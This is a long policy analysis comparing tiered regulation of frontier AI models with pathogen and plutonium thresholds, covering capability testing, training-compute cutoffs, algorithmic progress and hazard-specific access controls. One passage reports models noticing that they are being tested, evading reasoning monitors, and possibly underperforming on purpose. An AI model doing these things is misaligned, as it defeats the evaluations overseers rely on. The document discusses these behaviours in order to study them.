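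The nearest biological equivalent is gain-of-function research, which alters an organism in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Here too, the hazard may exist only once the experiment has succeeded. American policy handles the most worrying cases without relying on tiers. A July 2026 policy ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and created a board to review proposals, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks.

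For less extreme modifications, NIH tells researchers to begin with the risk groups of the organisms that supplied the genes and to consider the highest one first. It also warns that a combination can be more dangerous than any of its sources. In a draft policy that would replace the guidelines, NIH (2026) asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents.

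### Before training

Before training, an AI developer knows the data and the planned compute, and can use the compute to forecast fairly well how accurately the finished model will predict text on average. Forecasting a specific ability is much harder, because a small improvement in average accuracy can make a large difference to performance on a long task.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but the large effect of small improvements per step is one reason that abilities can seem to appear suddenly.

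The suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and a test that gave credit for each correct step would have shown steady progress. Such a test is useful to a developer who already knows which tasks to track. It is less useful to a regulator setting a tier before training, who would have to list the dangerous tasks in advance, break them into steps, and know how reliable each step must be. Partial credit also matters less for misuse, because people who misuse a model usually care about the finished result.

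Developers can learn more about a model's capabilities before training ends by pausing at intervals to test it. A biologist studying a modified organism can similarly work in small stages and stop when something looks wrong. But an unfinished model has not yet had post-training, so it may do badly at tasks the finished assistant will do well.

### Between training and thorough testing

Even after a model is trained, finding its abilities is slow. Marshall and colleagues distinguish several kinds of biological test. Multiple-choice exams measure what a model knows. Harder tests pose practical problems, such as explaining why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare the model's answers with experts' answers. Trials with human volunteers measure whether the model helps people do the work. These trials come closest to measuring the danger, but they are expensive and slow, and ethics limits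 what researchers can ask volunteers to do.

The largest public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt real laboratory tasks of the kind virologists do, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance.

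With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

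The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It also shows that a high score on a biology exam is a poor measure of practical help. A tier based on the exam would have made the models look more dangerous than they did in the laboratory. But by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the companies had released better models than the ones the volunteers used, so a regulator who waits for the best evidence will always be assessing an older model.

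*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, examines a different weakness of tests. They collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When a model had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every slightly changed version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in seeing images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do but don't show how badly it can fail.

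Whether a tier should measure a model's best performance, its reliability or its worst performance depends on the hazard. A hacker can have a model try an attack a hundred times and needs only one success, so the model's best performance matters more than its reliability. A novice following a model's laboratory instructions may not know which one is wrong, so an unreliable model is less useful to them. For a model that runs part of a power grid, the danger is its worst performance. A single score cannot cover all three cases, even when the test is accurate.

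Testing becomes harder still when a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes more signs of this than in the previous model, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar problem. The model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, thought further experiments would be necessary before it could draw much from its results about the model's behavior.

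This matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive its users. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass them and still be dangerous. Tests of ability are more robust, since a model that recognizes a chemistry exam still has to know the chemistry to pass. Recognizing the test undermines the result only if the model deliberately underperforms, and testers can partly counter that by training the model further on similar tasks. Biosafety has no equivalent problem, because a bacterium grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

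The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats these problems as a general gap between tests and real risk. According to the report, pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in practice, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

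### After release

Even a perfect test on the day of release would go out of date, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from the same weights. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute. These improvements usually took about 1% of the original compute at that time, though developers now use far more compute for this stage. On those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Some of these gains come before release, but others come later, as the developer adds tools or customers train the model for their own purposes.

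Users can also combine models. Marshall and colleagues tested whether different models refuse the same dangerous biology questions, because a user refused by one model can ask another that may answer. If one model explains a procedure and another corrects the user's mistakes, the pair could be more dangerous than tests of either model alone would suggest.

The pathogen rules require a new assessment when a pathogen changes. NIH tells researchers to consider higher containment for a modified strain they know is more hazardous than its parent, and they can request lower containment for a strain that has permanently lost its ability to cause disease. A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to retest a model whenever the developer adds a major tool or trains the model further.

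Retesting a modified model works reasonably well when one company runs it, since the company knows what it has changed and can withdraw the new version if the tests go badly. It works much less well for open-weight models, because thousands of people may modify the same model, most of them harmlessly, without having to tell the original developer or a regulator. A programmer who modifies one may be working alone at home, without the institutional biosafety committee that usually oversees a biologist modifying a dangerous organism.

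### Borrowing the previous model's tier

One objection is that a new model is rarely a complete surprise, because its developer usually trains it with much the same methods and data as the previous model, plus more compute and some improvements. Regulators could therefore give the new model a provisional tier based on its predecessor's and revise that tier after testing, much as NIH did with SARS-CoV-2.

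Developers already do something like this, and their recent experience offers some support. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in abilities relevant to biological weapons. They also report that Anthropic said Opus 4.8 without its safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but took precautions with both because Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier warning threshold. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in the "High" category for biology and chemistry. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

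These are the companies' own judgments, and most compare releases only a few months apart, when one would expect small differences, but these can add up. If testers cannot detect an improvement of less than 10%, ten successive models could each look unchanged from the one before, while the last was about 2.6 times as capable as the model that preceded the first (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59). Testers can avoid this by comparing every model with the same old one, but they have to keep it available and repeat the same tests.

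Officials first put SARS-CoV-2 in a group that proved too high, whereas a provisional tier copied from an AI model's predecessor will tend to be too low, because each generation is usually more capable than the last. A cautious regulator would have to place the new model higher than its predecessor until tests justified moving it down. Developers would dislike this, since many models would spend their first months under duties they turned out not to need. A company that had no earlier model, or had distilled someone else's, would also need a different basis for comparison.

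Such comparisons can fail badly, as they did in mathematics in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before. Somebody who had assessed the best models at the start of 2026 would probably have expected steady improvement at mathematics, but not these results by the end of the year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh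 Patel moved his forecasts of AI progress earlier, largely because these results had come so quickly.

A jump in a model's mathematical ability does not mean that it has become more dangerous in biology. Software can check a proof in minutes, so a model can practice on millions of problems and its developer can quickly check the answers. Laboratory work requires people, equipment and time, and most volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed even with help. Provisional tiers are therefore probably safer for biological risks than for hacking, where, as in mathematics, a model can practice quickly and find out at once whether an attack has worked.

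## Training compute as a dividing line while algorithms improve

A regulator who wants to decide before a training run begins whether it needs oversight cannot wait for tests of the finished model. The developer knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts, and most lawmakers who have tried to define a frontier model have relied on training compute.

Heim and Koessler make a careful case for using training compute as the dividing line. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it. One of Nvidia's A100 chips performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of them about a year. Newer chips are much faster, but a run of that size still needs a large data center, and a developer who rents one leaves a record with the cloud provider, which could confirm the total without revealing the developer's data or methods.

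Compute also correlates with what a model can do. As training compute grows, a model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, and models with smaller errors tend to have more abilities. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a legal threshold therefore usually gets a weaker model, although distillation can avoid this. But each curve describes one set of training methods, and the methods keep improving.

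### The lines in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and federal bills still use the threshold. The table draws on the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, and a policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June.

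| Law or proposal | Cutoff | Status | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Law | Developers may rebut the presumption of risk |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Law | Strictest duties only for developers with high revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Law | Adopted California's language in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Law | Matches California's definition |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Federal bill | Counts later substantial modifications |
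| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Company proposal | Also requires high revenue or research spending |

In Europe, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk," but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's definition does not allow this, so even a mediocre model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model there.

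New York's law originally also required that a model's training compute cost at least $100 million, and it extended to models distilled from large ones. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. Computing gets cheaper every year, so the cost floor would gradually have exempted more models. Without it, the law will cover a growing number of cheap training runs. Removing the distillation provision narrows the law by excluding small models that learned their abilities from a covered one.

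The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration chose it, and the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. The original cutoff was therefore a guess about models that nobody had built. Such a guess is a reasonable starting point for a reporting requirement but a poor measure of danger.

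### How quickly the lines erode

Suppose that a certain ability takes *C* operations to train today, and that better methods divide the compute needed by *g* every year. After *t* years, the compute needed is

*C* / *g*^*t*.

With *g* = 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026. That is well below even the EU's line of 10^25. The compute required falls below that line after about 25 months.

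The value of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They collected more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023, and estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score. The requirement halved about every eight months, which gives *g* ≈ 2.8. Their range was five to 14 months per halving. At 14 months, the 2023 ability would take 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 2026, still above the EU's line. At five months, it would take about 7 × 10^23, well below it.

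DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, offers a rough check. It has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most standard tests with about a sixth of the compute, which implies a *g* of at least 2.8. Part of that gain may have come from distillation rather than better training methods. Either way, a model that outperformed the best model of early 2023 fell below every line in the table.

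Both figures are now old. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) still used the threefold estimate in July 2025, but the data behind that estimate end before developers began training models to reason at length, and before AI systems did much of the research on new training methods. Each of these changes could have raised *g*. The estimate is also based on text prediction, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, could fall faster or slower.

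Erosion doesn't prove that dangerous models already fall below the cutoff. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 would have been larger than any on the market, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, even mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. A model that matches the 2023 one with less compute may therefore pose little biological danger. The danger may instead begin with today's leading models, which took about 10^27 operations according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In that case, at *g* = 3, developers could produce the same abilities with 10^26 operations by early 2029 and with 10^25 by early 2031. At *g* = 5, they could do so by the spring of 2028 and the fall of 2029. A cutoff well below the frontier would therefore still cover dangerous models for a time, and how long depends on *g*.

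### Ordinary models above the line

Spending on training has grown even faster than algorithms have improved. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a fixed compute threshold also covers a growing number of models that are not at the frontier.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of frontier AI models. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

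| | April 2025 (estimated count) | End of 2028 (median forecast) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI forecasts roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If the number grows at a constant rate between those dates, it would be between about 55 and 105 at the end of 2028, depending on whether the dates mean the beginning or the end of the year. Kumar and Manning's median is in the middle of that range.

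The forecasts also agree with the little public information about current models. If the leading models are at about 10^27, the American line of 10^26 is now a factor of ten below them. Kumar and Manning expected developers to release 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run (their 90% interval is 6 to 35), which suggests that around 15 models released in 2026 crossed 10^26. Adding those from 2025 gives a total not far from Epoch AI's 30. This total is an inference, and an exact count is difficult because developers often keep their training compute secret.

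A law could cover fewer models than forecast, because some will be available only in China and image generators may not count as general-purpose. It could also cover more, because it may apply to companies that modify somebody else's large model, which the forecasts leave out. Whether 81 models is too many depends on what the law requires. An agency could read 81 safety reports a year, but it could hardly run 81 laboratory trials with volunteers.

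A fixed compute line can be too high and too low at the same time because the two complaints use different standards. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the best model's effective compute (its compute adjusted for better methods) grows twelvefold, while that of a model exactly on the line grows only threefold. Each year, the model on the line can do more than its predecessor but is further behind the best, so the line looks too high when judged by what models can do and too low when judged by their distance from the best.

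Whether a compute threshold should track a model's absolute capability or its distance from the frontier depends on the hazard. Instructions for making a pathogen will be as useful to a terrorist next year as they are today, however good other models become, so the threshold for biological weapons should fall as algorithms improve. For hacking, distance from the frontier matters more, because defenders with better models may find and fix the flaws first. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a compute threshold in either direction, including how well society has adapted to the danger.

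Kumar and Manning also tested a line that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. This solves the counting problem, since the number of covered models stays at around 15 a year. But it is poorly suited to catching biological risks. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, a new model trained with the same compute as today's leaders would fall outside the tier in about 20 months, even though better methods would by then make it considerably more capable than they are.

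### Compute that the training total leaves out

A training-compute threshold does not count the compute a model uses to reason before it answers. The Center for Data Innovation therefore considers training compute a poor measure of reasoning models.

The amounts of compute are tiny compared with training. The trillion-weight model described earlier needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. A hacker who uses it to generate 100,000 tokens of reasoning about how to break into a system needs 2 × 10^17 operations. A thousand such attempts take 2 × 10^20, or about a week on one A100 chip. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Adding the hacker's compute to the training total would leave the model in the same tier, since 2 × 10^20 is only one five-hundred-thousandth of 10^26.

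A regulator could also set a threshold for computing capacity, measured in operations per second. Biden's order did this for large computing clusters, alongside its threshold for models. Such a rule could reveal a company or government running a hundred thousand copies of a model, but it would do nothing about a hacker with one chip.

Even the training total depends on what counts as training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because later training added little to the total and customers retrain the same model too often for anyone to keep measuring it. An explanatory passage in the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The FRONTIER Act's July text also counts substantial later modifications.

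Whether to count compute used after pre-training matters more now that later training takes a larger share of the total. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 afterward would exceed 10^26 under the EU's method but fall far below it under Heim and Koessler's. Their reason for leaving out later training has weakened, though their practical objection about customers still applies.

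### Whether limits on compute would slow the erosion

If better algorithms make a compute threshold less useful, governments might try to slow algorithmic progress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would let a federal agency limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or how many resources they put into developing frontier models. Compute is the obvious resource to limit.

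Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether limits of this kind would have worked in the past. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the number of operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many would have fit under various caps.

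About half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips per researcher or company. Developing the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 2.5 million times less than 10^26, on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the improvements used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, although some of these needed a lot of hardware to test.

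Barnett counted only the experiments the papers described, which leaves out failed attempts and later work to confirm that ideas hold up at large scale. Published papers also contain little about what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google developed privately, and the study doesn't cover post-training improvements. These gaps mostly make the innovations appear to have needed less compute than they did. However, researchers under a cap would have used less compute.

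The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Among improvements that needed a significant amount, it rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about a thousand H100 chips, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But the cap would apply to experiments using 100 times less compute than the models American laws cover, and enforcing it would mean monitoring many more organizations than a 10^26 threshold does. Barnett concludes that compute caps would need to be combined with other legal measures.

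### Skill also reduces the plutonium a bomb needs

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem. Critics have long argued that the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium is out of date because a skilled designer needs less. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine estimated in 1995 that a 20-kiloton bomb, close in yield to the one dropped on Nagasaki, takes about 6 kg for a designer with little skill and about 3 kg for a very skilled one. For a one-kiloton bomb, the very skilled designer would need only about 1 kg. The IAEA's figure allows for losses during manufacture, but those losses explain only part of the gap.

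So a fixed cutoff can go wrong for plutonium too, and part of the difference from AI is only speed. Suppose the entire gap between 8 kg and 1 kg had opened since 1980, which exaggerates the change because weapons designers already had much of the skill by then. The change would still be less than 5% a year, and a regulator could keep the cutoff within a factor of two of the right value by revising it about every 15 years. With *g* = 3, an AI regulator would have to revise it about every eight months.

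Below a certain mass of plutonium, no amount of skill will produce a nuclear explosion. A given AI ability presumably requires some minimum amount of compute too, but nobody knows how much, so a regulator can't set a permanent threshold at that minimum. Bomb-design skill also stays mostly inside a few secret programs, whereas AI developers publish many of their methods, and one good paper can lower the compute that everyone needs.

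How fast algorithms improve determines which institutions can keep the compute threshold up to date. In the EU, the European Commission can amend the threshold itself, and the law requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That process might suit plutonium, but it is too slow for AI unless Congress starts acting much faster.

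LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common compromise in which Congress writes a general definition into the statute and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would similarly review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. But to decide how far to move the compute threshold, an agency needs current evidence of what models of various sizes can do, which requires the difficult tests that the threshold was supposed to let regulators postpone.

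### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these problems. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they would not use it alone to decide which protections a model needs. They propose using compute as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed the line would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine the stricter duties. A regulator could impose some precautions at the line, provided developers could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

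The EU's rebuttable presumption comes close to this. The filter is a tier with light duties, followed by a second set of tiers based on capability thresholds. A harmless model that is classified too high then only has to be tested, but a dangerous model below the line might never be tested. The line should therefore be set low, and the lighter the filter's duties are, the lower it can be.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks how existing laws use the thresholds, which is mostly to decide who deserves a closer look. Their argument is stronger for the light duties, but Hooker's point about change has held up. Heim and Koessler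 call the effect of better algorithms gradual, but that description fits a threefold change every year only if regulators can keep up.

The placement of the compute threshold became a political dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The next day David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the bill's 10^25 threshold on X. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." EconoTimes reports that he added on November 30 that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small developers.

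Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, since it is about a hundred times below the leading models. His prediction about Silicon Valley is harder to support. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 notable models above that line at the end of 2028, and a rule would reach most startups only if it also covered everyone who modifies a large model. Anthropic's June framework would exempt companies without large revenue or research budgets, so if the bill keeps that test, few startups would have to comply. The hundredfold gap also keeps the line useful for longer. At *g* = 3, it would take about four years for better methods to let a model trained below the line match today's leading models, whereas a line drawn at today's frontier would begin to miss equally capable models almost immediately.

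Safety advocates attacked the same draft for a different reason. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. A low threshold does little if the duties it triggers are weak. Sacks's critics and Anthropic's critics were arguing about different parts of the same tier.

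Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, rejects compute thresholds on other grounds. In 2025, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules should apply to the companies that spend the most on AI research, regardless of the size of any particular model. Better algorithms don't make such a threshold less effective, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train usually spends the savings on more research. But a spending threshold doesn't identify which of the company's models are dangerous, and it leaves out a small company that uses the cheaper method.

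## Single-hazard materials and general-purpose models

Even if a regulator found a measure of a model's overall capability that stayed valid as algorithms improved, it would still be a single number, and a frontier model can cause several largely unrelated kinds of harm.

### General-purpose use and dual use

A model is general-purpose when the same weights can be used, unchanged, for tasks that have no hazard in common. For example, one model can translate a contract, find a flaw in a bank's software and explain how a virus enters a cell. These tasks could lead to a mistranslated contract, a bank theft and an epidemic, which require different precautions.

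Dual use is a narrower idea than general purpose, and means that one thing has both a civil and a military application. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power plants can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector can tell which they are doing by measuring the uranium's enrichment. Many of a frontier model's individual skills are dual use. Finding software flaws, for example, helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. But one model has a great many of these skills, and no single measurement covers them all.

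### How few hazards the older tiers cover

Plutonium can harm people in three main ways, all known since the 1940s. Someone can make a bomb from it, an accident can scatter it as dust that people inhale, and too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. Regulators use separate scales for accidental release, theft, and diversion by a government, but each starts from the amount of material.

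When a building holds several isotopes, the Energy Department divides the quantity of each by that isotope's threshold and adds the fractions. The sum makes sense because every isotope contributes to the same harm, a dose of radiation.

Even pathogens need two scales, since biosafety levels address accidents and the select agent list addresses theft. The two can diverge, as they did when *Brucella* came off the list but kept its biosafety levels. Two or three scales are still manageable, but a general-purpose model, unlike a pathogen, can gain unrelated dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

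### One model in several places

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model differently for each hazard. Mythos 5 was more capable at hacking than any other model the company had tested. In chemistry and biology, Anthropic treated it as able to help make known types of weapon (which it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2), and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 remained well below the company's own engineers at automating AI research.

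Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both fall short of CB-2, but Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The two models would share a tier on a scale based on biological weapons but not on one based on hacking.

One number may not be enough to rate a general-purpose model, because each danger has its own cutoff, and the dangers can pass their cutoffs at very different times even if the newest model is always the best at everything. The best objection is that a model's skills tend to improve together. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for hacking, and attributes whatever hacking skill it has to general improvement. One number would be enough if every skill rose in lockstep, and successive models from one company come fairly close to this. Specialized models do not fit this pattern at all, since a model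 that designs proteins may be unable to write code.

A model's skills are uneven even within biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed the company's mind.

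### Two invented models

Testers score two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 10 on three hazards. Alder scores 8 for hacking, 2 for biology and 1 for manipulating people. Birch scores 6, 5 and 4 on the same hazards. Scores below 4 belong in Tier 1, where the developer only has to publish its test results. Scores from 4 to just under 7 belong in Tier 2, where the developer must also filter and monitor requests. Scores of 7 or higher belong in Tier 3, where only vetted users may have access.

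| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 8, Tier 3: vetted users only, for every task | 6, Tier 2: filters and monitoring for every task |
| Average score | 3.7, Tier 1: published results only | 5, Tier 2: filters and monitoring for every task |
| Each hazard separately | Vetted users for hacking, published results for the rest | Filters and monitoring for all three hazards |

Averaging gives the worst result, because it puts the better hacking tool in the lowest tier. If the testers add a fourth hazard and Alder scores 0 on it, Alder's average also drops to 2.75, although it is as dangerous as before. Averaging also assumes that a 5 for hacking and a 5 for biology represent the same amount of harm. Isotopes have a common unit of harm, but nobody has one for AI.

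Tiering a system by its highest score prevents low scores elsewhere from hiding a danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a version of this rule, which puts a system in the highest tier it reaches on any of four axes: capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. But each added test makes the rule stricter. If each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly putting a harmless model in the top tier, three tests do so 27% of the time and ten tests 65% of the time. The rule also requires a translator to be vetted before using Alder, because Alder is good at hacking.

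Scoring each hazard separately avoids both problems for rules about who may use a model and for what, but it doesn't work for rules about guarding the weights. A thief who steals Alder's weights gets its hacking ability along with its translation ability, so the developer has to guard the weights according to the model's most dangerous ability.

### What each kind of restriction costs

Restricting a whole model because of one hazard also withholds its harmless uses. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with the first model of its Mythos class. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient and let only a handful of organizations use the model. Less than three months later, in June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests.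 Until then, people outside those organizations could not use a model of this class even for ordinary programming.

Restricting only the hazardous use avoids that wait, but the safeguards have to hold. Soon after the release, a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) prompted American export controls, and customers lost access to Fable 5. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that access returned around the start of July, with a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a hundred of them give the company a good chance to notice and close the account.

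Safeguards also block harmless requests, and when dangerous requests are rare, the harmless ones blocked can far outnumber the dangerous ones. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 96% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million questions, it blocks 96 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The people wrongly blocked include the biologists who would gain the most from a better model. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions, which limited most researchers in those fields to its less capable Opus models.

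Developers have gradually made their filters more precise. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 85% in August, with virology and toxicology still off limits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same change more narrowly, saying that the filters trigger 85% less often on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. Fable 5.1 could also look for software flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted, but not write exploits for them. Its safeguards still lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, to 55.8%, compared with 60.9% for the same model with looser safeguards.

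### Fable, Mythos and trusted users

That looser version is Claude Mythos, and the pair is the clearest current example of sorting access by hazard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
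| Who can use it | Any subscriber or developer | Vetted organizations in security and the life sciences |
| Hacking requests | If flagged, usually go to Claude Opus 4.8 | Looser safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program |
| Biology requests | If flagged, usually go to Claude Opus 5 | Looser safeguards through the Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Price per million output tokens | $40 | $40 |

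The weights are identical, so a tier assigned to the weights could not distinguish the two. The restrictions depend on who is asking and for what purpose, and they are loosened one hazard at a time. When Anthropic opened its life-science program for Mythos 5.1, it kept every other safeguard in place, so vetted biologists did not also gain access to the model's hacking capabilities.

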